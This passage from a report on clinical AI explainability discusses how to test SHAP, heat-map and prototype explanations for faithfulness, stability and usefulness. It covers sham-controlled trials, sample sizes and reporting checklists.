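The main reply is that validation describes a model's average performance, while a clinician has to decide about one patient. Someone who disagrees with a score of 92 needs a reason to accept or reject it. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients, too, should be able to contest an AI diagnosis. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, makes a similar case for decisions about credit and insurance in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026).

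The ImmunoScore's example screen illustrates this argument. Adults at rest normally take about 12 to 20 breaths a minute, so a recorded rate of 63 could easily be a typing error. If a nurse counts 23, the team has good reason to correct the value and request a new score. No validation study could have revealed that error, but the nurse could have found it from the list of recorded values alone. The SHAP bars add only a suggestion of which of the 22 values to check first, which is a modest benefit.

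A heat map gives a radiologist much less to contest than a named finding does. Ploug and Holm's list of what people need to contest a diagnosis consists mostly of information about the system: the data it uses, its possible biases, its performance, and how the work is divided between software and staff. A manufacturer could provide nearly all of this without post hoc explanations.

The case for validation is strongest where US law relies most on clinicians' own review. The FDA examined the ImmunoScore's accuracy before Prenosis could sell it, but it does not check the accuracy of exempt software before sale. A clinician using an exempt tool may notice that one patient's blood pressure is wrong. But if the tool misses a third of the cases in patients over 80, the clinician could not discover this from individual explanations, however many they read, because it requires the outcomes of many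 patients.

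## Studies that would show an explanation is fit for clinical use

The FDA authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore without evidence that its SHAP bars were correct or that they improved decisions, and no regulator has set a test that an explanation must pass. Four FDA researchers have outlined such a test for CNN-based devices, as a research proposal, not agency guidance. It is a good starting point, but it sets no passing scores, and one of its steps comes too early.

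### Four criteria from FDA researchers

Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, assess an explanation on four criteria, in this order:

- Consistency: small changes to the input, such as noise or a slight rotation, should barely change the explanation. The similarity or overlap of the two heat maps measures this.
- Plausibility: the explanation should match what an expert would mark, which developers can measure as overlap with an outline.
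- Fidelity, their word for faithfulness: the explanation should change when developers randomise the network's weights, and removing what it highlights should change the output.
- Usefulness: clinicians should do a task better or faster with the explanation than without it.

Developers can check the first three on existing data, so they can discard a poor explanation before asking clinicians to spend time on it.

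Lago and colleagues tried those three on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion at a known place. They explained a lesion detector with two variants of Grad-CAM. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network and records how the score changes, while Eigen CAM extracts the main pattern in the feature maps without using the score. Both heat maps shifted noticeably with radiation dose and rotation, although the detector's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM matched the lesions better. Masking the region it highlighted also made the detector less accurate, whereas masking Eigen CAM's region did not.

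One of their examples of high fidelity is doubtful. Masking the brightest region changed the heat map a lot but left the prediction the same, which suggests the network did not need that region.

The order of the criteria is a bigger problem. A heat map that correctly shows that a model relies on a hospital's marker would fail the plausibility test and never reach the fidelity test. Lago and colleagues recognise that an explanation can be faithful but implausible, yet their sequence would discard such an explanation. Developers should test fidelity first and treat a faithful but implausible explanation as a warning about the model.

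### Five questions about prototypes

Le and colleagues recommend evaluating prototype explanations at five levels, each with its own question:

1. If the model also uses other information, does its prediction change when developers switch the prototypes off?
2. Does the match with a prototype weaken when they remove the highlighted region?
3. Does the prediction change when they remove the prototype?
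4. Do experts find the prototype clinically meaningful?
5. Do clinicians make better decisions with the explanation than with the prediction alone?

| What the evidence would show | Lago and colleagues | Le and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Similar inputs get similar explanations | Consistency | No level |
| The explanation reflects what the model used | Fidelity | Levels 1 to 3 |
| Experts agree with the explanation | Plausibility | Level 4 |
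| Clinicians do better with it | Usefulness | Level 5 |

The five levels put faithfulness before plausibility and split faithfulness into separate links, because a prototype can drive the prediction while the box on the screen surrounds the wrong part of the image. None of the studies in the survey's detailed analysis tested both whether the highlighted region produced the match to the prototype and whether that match produced the prediction. Only the fetal ultrasound study reached level 5.

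Neither scheme includes a threshold for an acceptable result. Lago and colleagues leave thresholds to be set for each application, so the pass conditions suggested below are starting points for debate.

### Benchmarks with a known reason for each answer

The first study should use a task in which the developer knows what the model relied on. For patient records, *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) uses artificial formulas, such as a weighted sum of the variables. In a nonlinear formula, a variable's importance differs from case to case, so the framework changes the variable's value and estimates how much it contributes to the output in each case.

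A clinical version could keep real patients' values, with their correlations, and replace the outcomes with ones generated by a known formula. An ensemble trained on those outcomes might use haematocrit where the formula uses haemoglobin, so the formula alone would not be enough to judge whether an explanation of the model is correct. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol from text classification that addresses this problem, in which researchers plant a shortcut, verify that the trained model uses it, and only then check whether the explanation ranks it near the top.

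The developer also has to choose in advance which question the explanation should answer. In the lactate tree, the SHAP values against the stable reference patient rank lactate and blood pressure correctly but understate how much correcting either one would lower the risk. A display that only ranks variables could pass if it put the most influential one first for, say, 95% of patients, but one that doctors would use to judge the size of an effect would need a stricter test.

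For images, Wilming, Ozseker and colleagues (2026), in *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images*, add lesions to healthy brain MRI slices. A generator fills a chosen box, and every pixel outside it stays identical:

new image = (1 − m) ⊙ healthy image + m ⊙ generated content

Here m is 1 inside the box and 0 elsewhere. If the boxes are placed at random, any evidence that separates the two classes must lie inside them.

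The lesions may look more realistic than they are. The generators learned from brain scans to which researchers had added lesions made of smoothed noise, not from scans of patients with disease. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, one generator's images were about as far from the "diseased" scans (41.69) as the healthy scans were (41.75). Wilming and colleagues point out that the unchanged background dominates this measure, so it is a poor test of how realistic the lesions are.

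Bright lesions can also make a heat map look better than it is. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that attribution methods may highlight whatever stands out, whether or not it carries information. A fair benchmark would include faint lesions and conspicuous harmless objects that appear equally often in both classes. A method would pass if its heat maps ranked the lesion above the harmless object in nearly every image where erasing the lesion changes the model's score and erasing the object does not.

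Developers should fix the details of such erasure tests before running them. Poolpol and colleagues list what replaces the removed patches, how large the patches are, and whether the test tracks the score for the predicted class or the correct one. When the explanation is for a wrong prediction, the test should track the predicted class.

### Stability after retraining, at a new hospital and after an update

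*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) has a useful design. Elangovan and Ting trained three CNNs to sort chest X-rays into five classes and computed heat maps before and after fine-tuning, the stage of training that adjusts a network's earlier layers. They compared only the 2,430 X-rays that all three networks classified correctly both times, so no change in a heat map could be due to a corrected mistake.

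| Overlap of the maps before and after fine-tuning | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network by one method and DenseNet201 by the other. A manufacturer could therefore report whichever method made its product look more stable, and Elangovan and Ting want regulatory submissions to name the method used.

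Their overlap score needs a comparison with chance. Two unrelated maps that each highlight a share p of the image overlap by about p / (2 − p). This is 0.18 if they highlight 30% of the image and 0.67 if they highlight 80%, so a method that colours most of the X-ray will look stable. The networks' performance score also rose during fine-tuning, from about 0.97 to at least 0.99, so some of the changes in the maps may reflect real changes in the networks. A repeat study should train each design several times to separate the effect of the design from that of the random seed.

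A study of model updates should compare the updated model with one that was simply retrained. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) makes this comparison for predictions, using 78,475 emergency department visits. When an update added data that only some patients had, the patients without it moved in the ranking more than they would have from retraining alone, but only if the new data improved prediction. The effect did not appear with gradient-boosted trees. The same design would work for explanations. The developer would retrain the old model several times, measure how much its explanations vary, and then measure how much more they change after the update.

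An explanation can change when a model is used at a new hospital, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the SHAP software takes its background patients from the local wards, and their average risk is 0.25 instead of 0.15. For a patient with a risk of 0.60, SHAP then divides 0.35 among the variables instead of 0.45. External testing is rare for prototypes. Of the 26 studies with visible explanations in Le and colleagues' survey, only four report results on data from a source not used for training.

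To pass, explanations for patients whose scores barely moved should change no more after an update than after plain retraining. The new explanations should also pass the same faithfulness test as the old ones at every hospital. They need not be identical to the old ones, since the model itself may have changed.

### A trial with a sham explanation

An explanation that passes these tests is ready for a randomised trial with four groups of clinicians. Each group would judge the same past cases with either no AI, the prediction alone, the prediction and its explanation, or the prediction and a sham explanation. The sham looks like a real explanation but contains no valid information about the case. For a heat map, it could be the map from another patient with the same predicted diagnosis. For a SHAP chart, the software could keep the patient's real values and shuffle the bars, because clinicians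 would notice a respiratory rate taken from another patient.

The sham group shows whether clinicians benefit from the content of an explanation or just from having more to look at. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues used such a control to test written summaries of SHAP values in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026). The summaries raised confidence but did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks. The control showed that the presence of text, not its content, caused this increase in confidence. The readers were two language models judging forecasts of household electricity use, so the result is weak evidence about doctors, but the design would also work in a clinical study.

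The trial's main outcome is the difference in average accuracy with and without the explanation, which *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) calls the explanation's behavioral value. Researchers should calculate it separately for cases the model gets right and cases it gets wrong, because a merely persuasive explanation improves accuracy when the model is right and reduces it when the model is wrong. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends recording how often clinicians override the software and whether it fails in particular groups of patients. It also suggests adding a trial arm that includes the model's uncertainty.

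The explanation would pass if clinicians who saw it caught more of the model's errors than both the prediction-only group and the sham group, without rejecting noticeably more correct predictions. Comparison with the group without AI would show whether clinicians do better with the system than without it. For example, if clinicians are right 80% of the time unaided, 70% when shown a wrong prediction, and 75% when also shown the explanation, the explanation recovers only half of the accuracy lost to the wrong prediction.

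Researchers should not show sham explanations during real care, since the shuffled explanations in the insulin study made good advice less helpful. A later trial on the wards could compare the prediction alone with the prediction plus an explanation, and measure unnecessary visits and delays in treatment.

### How many decisions the trial needs

Suppose clinicians shown only the prediction are right in 70% of the cases the model gets wrong, and the explanation is meant to raise this to 80%. With a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each arm needs

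n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2] / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

independent decisions on such cases. If the model errs in one case in ten, that takes about 2,900 readings per arm, or 11,600 for all four. The explanation has to beat two other groups, and the chance of both comparisons succeeding is below 80%, so a real trial would need somewhat more.

Readings by one clinician are not independent. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of decisions each clinician makes on wrong predictions and ρ is the correlation between those decisions. If each clinician reads 100 cases, ten of which the model gets wrong, and ρ is 0.1, the factor is 1.9. Each arm then needs about 550 decisions on wrong predictions, or 55 clinicians and 5,500 readings. The trial also needs many different errors, because if everyone reads the same ten, it mostly measures how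 clinicians respond to those ten.

Researchers can reduce the number of readings they need by including more cases that the model gets wrong. If the model is wrong in half the cases, 580 readings per arm are enough before the correction. But clinicians who keep seeing errors may become more suspicious of the model than they would be at work.

A study needs a larger sample to rule out harm from an explanation than to show a benefit. If the model is wrong in one case in ten, an explanation that raises clinicians' accuracy by 10 percentage points on those cases adds 1 point to their overall accuracy. A loss of 1.1 points on the cases the model gets right cancels that gain. If clinicians are right 95% of the time when the model is right, a study needs about 7,500 of these decisions per arm to rule out a loss of more than 1 point.

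These proportions reverse for an alert like eCARTv5's, because only 9.0% of scores at or above its first threshold preceded deterioration. It would take about 320 alerts to get 290 false ones and about 3,200 to get 290 true ones.

| Study | Clinicians who saw explanations | Their readings with a prediction | Readings with wrong or biased advice | Comparison with the prediction alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
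| Jabbour's X-ray study | 226 | 1,356 | 678 | Separate randomised group |
| Brain tumour grading | 35 | 875 | About 105 | Same surgeons, earlier |
| Simulated intensive care | 38 | 228 | 76 | None |

Jabbour's study comes closest to the required size, but it had no sham group and its biased model was sometimes right. A trial with 105 independent decisions per arm would detect the rise from 70% to 80% less than 40% of the time.

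Most studies are smaller still. Gambetti and colleagues list one with 112 participants, but some were developers, and the researchers used surveys, focus groups and think-aloud interviews. Ud Din and colleagues don't mark a study down for its size if it has at least 20 clinicians. They chose that number partly because it is about enough to estimate variation in a pilot. If 20 clinicians each read 50 cases, only about 100 of the 1,000 readings would involve a wrong prediction.

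### What developers and researchers should report

Lago and colleagues summarise their tests in an explainability card that covers the explanation feature as a whole, including the method, its intended users, its known failures and how the developer validated it. Günther and colleagues instead propose explanation cards that each accompany a single explanation and show the user which conclusions it supports.

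The medical example is a heart disease model that gives a 43-year-old patient a SHAP value of −0.22 for age. A doctor who sees SHAP values rise with age in similar patients may conclude that this patient's risk would be higher in ten years. That can be false, because changing the age also changes the SHAP values of the other variables. In one example, the SHAP values rise with age while the patient's predicted risk falls.

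The card therefore takes the patient's 50 nearest neighbours, varies each one's age in the model, and draws the largest and smallest resulting changes in the prediction as two lines. If the lines are close together, the doctor can use the plot to judge how age affects the prediction. If they are far apart, the card carries a warning not to use it that way.

Günther and colleagues support this with a theorem. If other variables account for at most ε of the variance in each SHAP value near the patient, a sum of one-variable curves matches the model there with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of variables. This guarantee weakens quickly as d grows. With eCARTv5's 97 inputs, even an ε of 0.0001 allows an error of 0.94. For a model with this many inputs, the lines on the card are more informative because they come from running the model. A study would still need to test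 whether doctors read them correctly.

Sarpong and Commey's 2026 checklist is for researchers who publish attributions. Its ten items cover:

- the model and the exact output explained, what counts as a variable, any processing before display, and the baseline;
- the rule for missing inputs, the path or sampling scheme, the mathematical conditions the method meets, and the approximation error and random seeds;
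- the result of a randomisation check, at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and the known failures that apply.

The ImmunoScore's public summary covers sampling and stability but lacks a measure of faithfulness. The checklist sets no pass marks and has no item on whether users make better decisions, so a study could complete all ten items even if its explanation doesn't help anyone.

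Two guidelines for reporting clinical studies of AI also don't require researchers to report the effect of the explanation separately from that of the prediction. CONSORT-AI, the 2020 extension of the main guideline for randomised trials, recommends that researchers specify the AI's output, explain how it contributed to decisions and describe any analysis of its errors. DECIDE-AI, published in 2022 for early studies in live care, recommends that they report how the software presented its output and when users departed from its advice.
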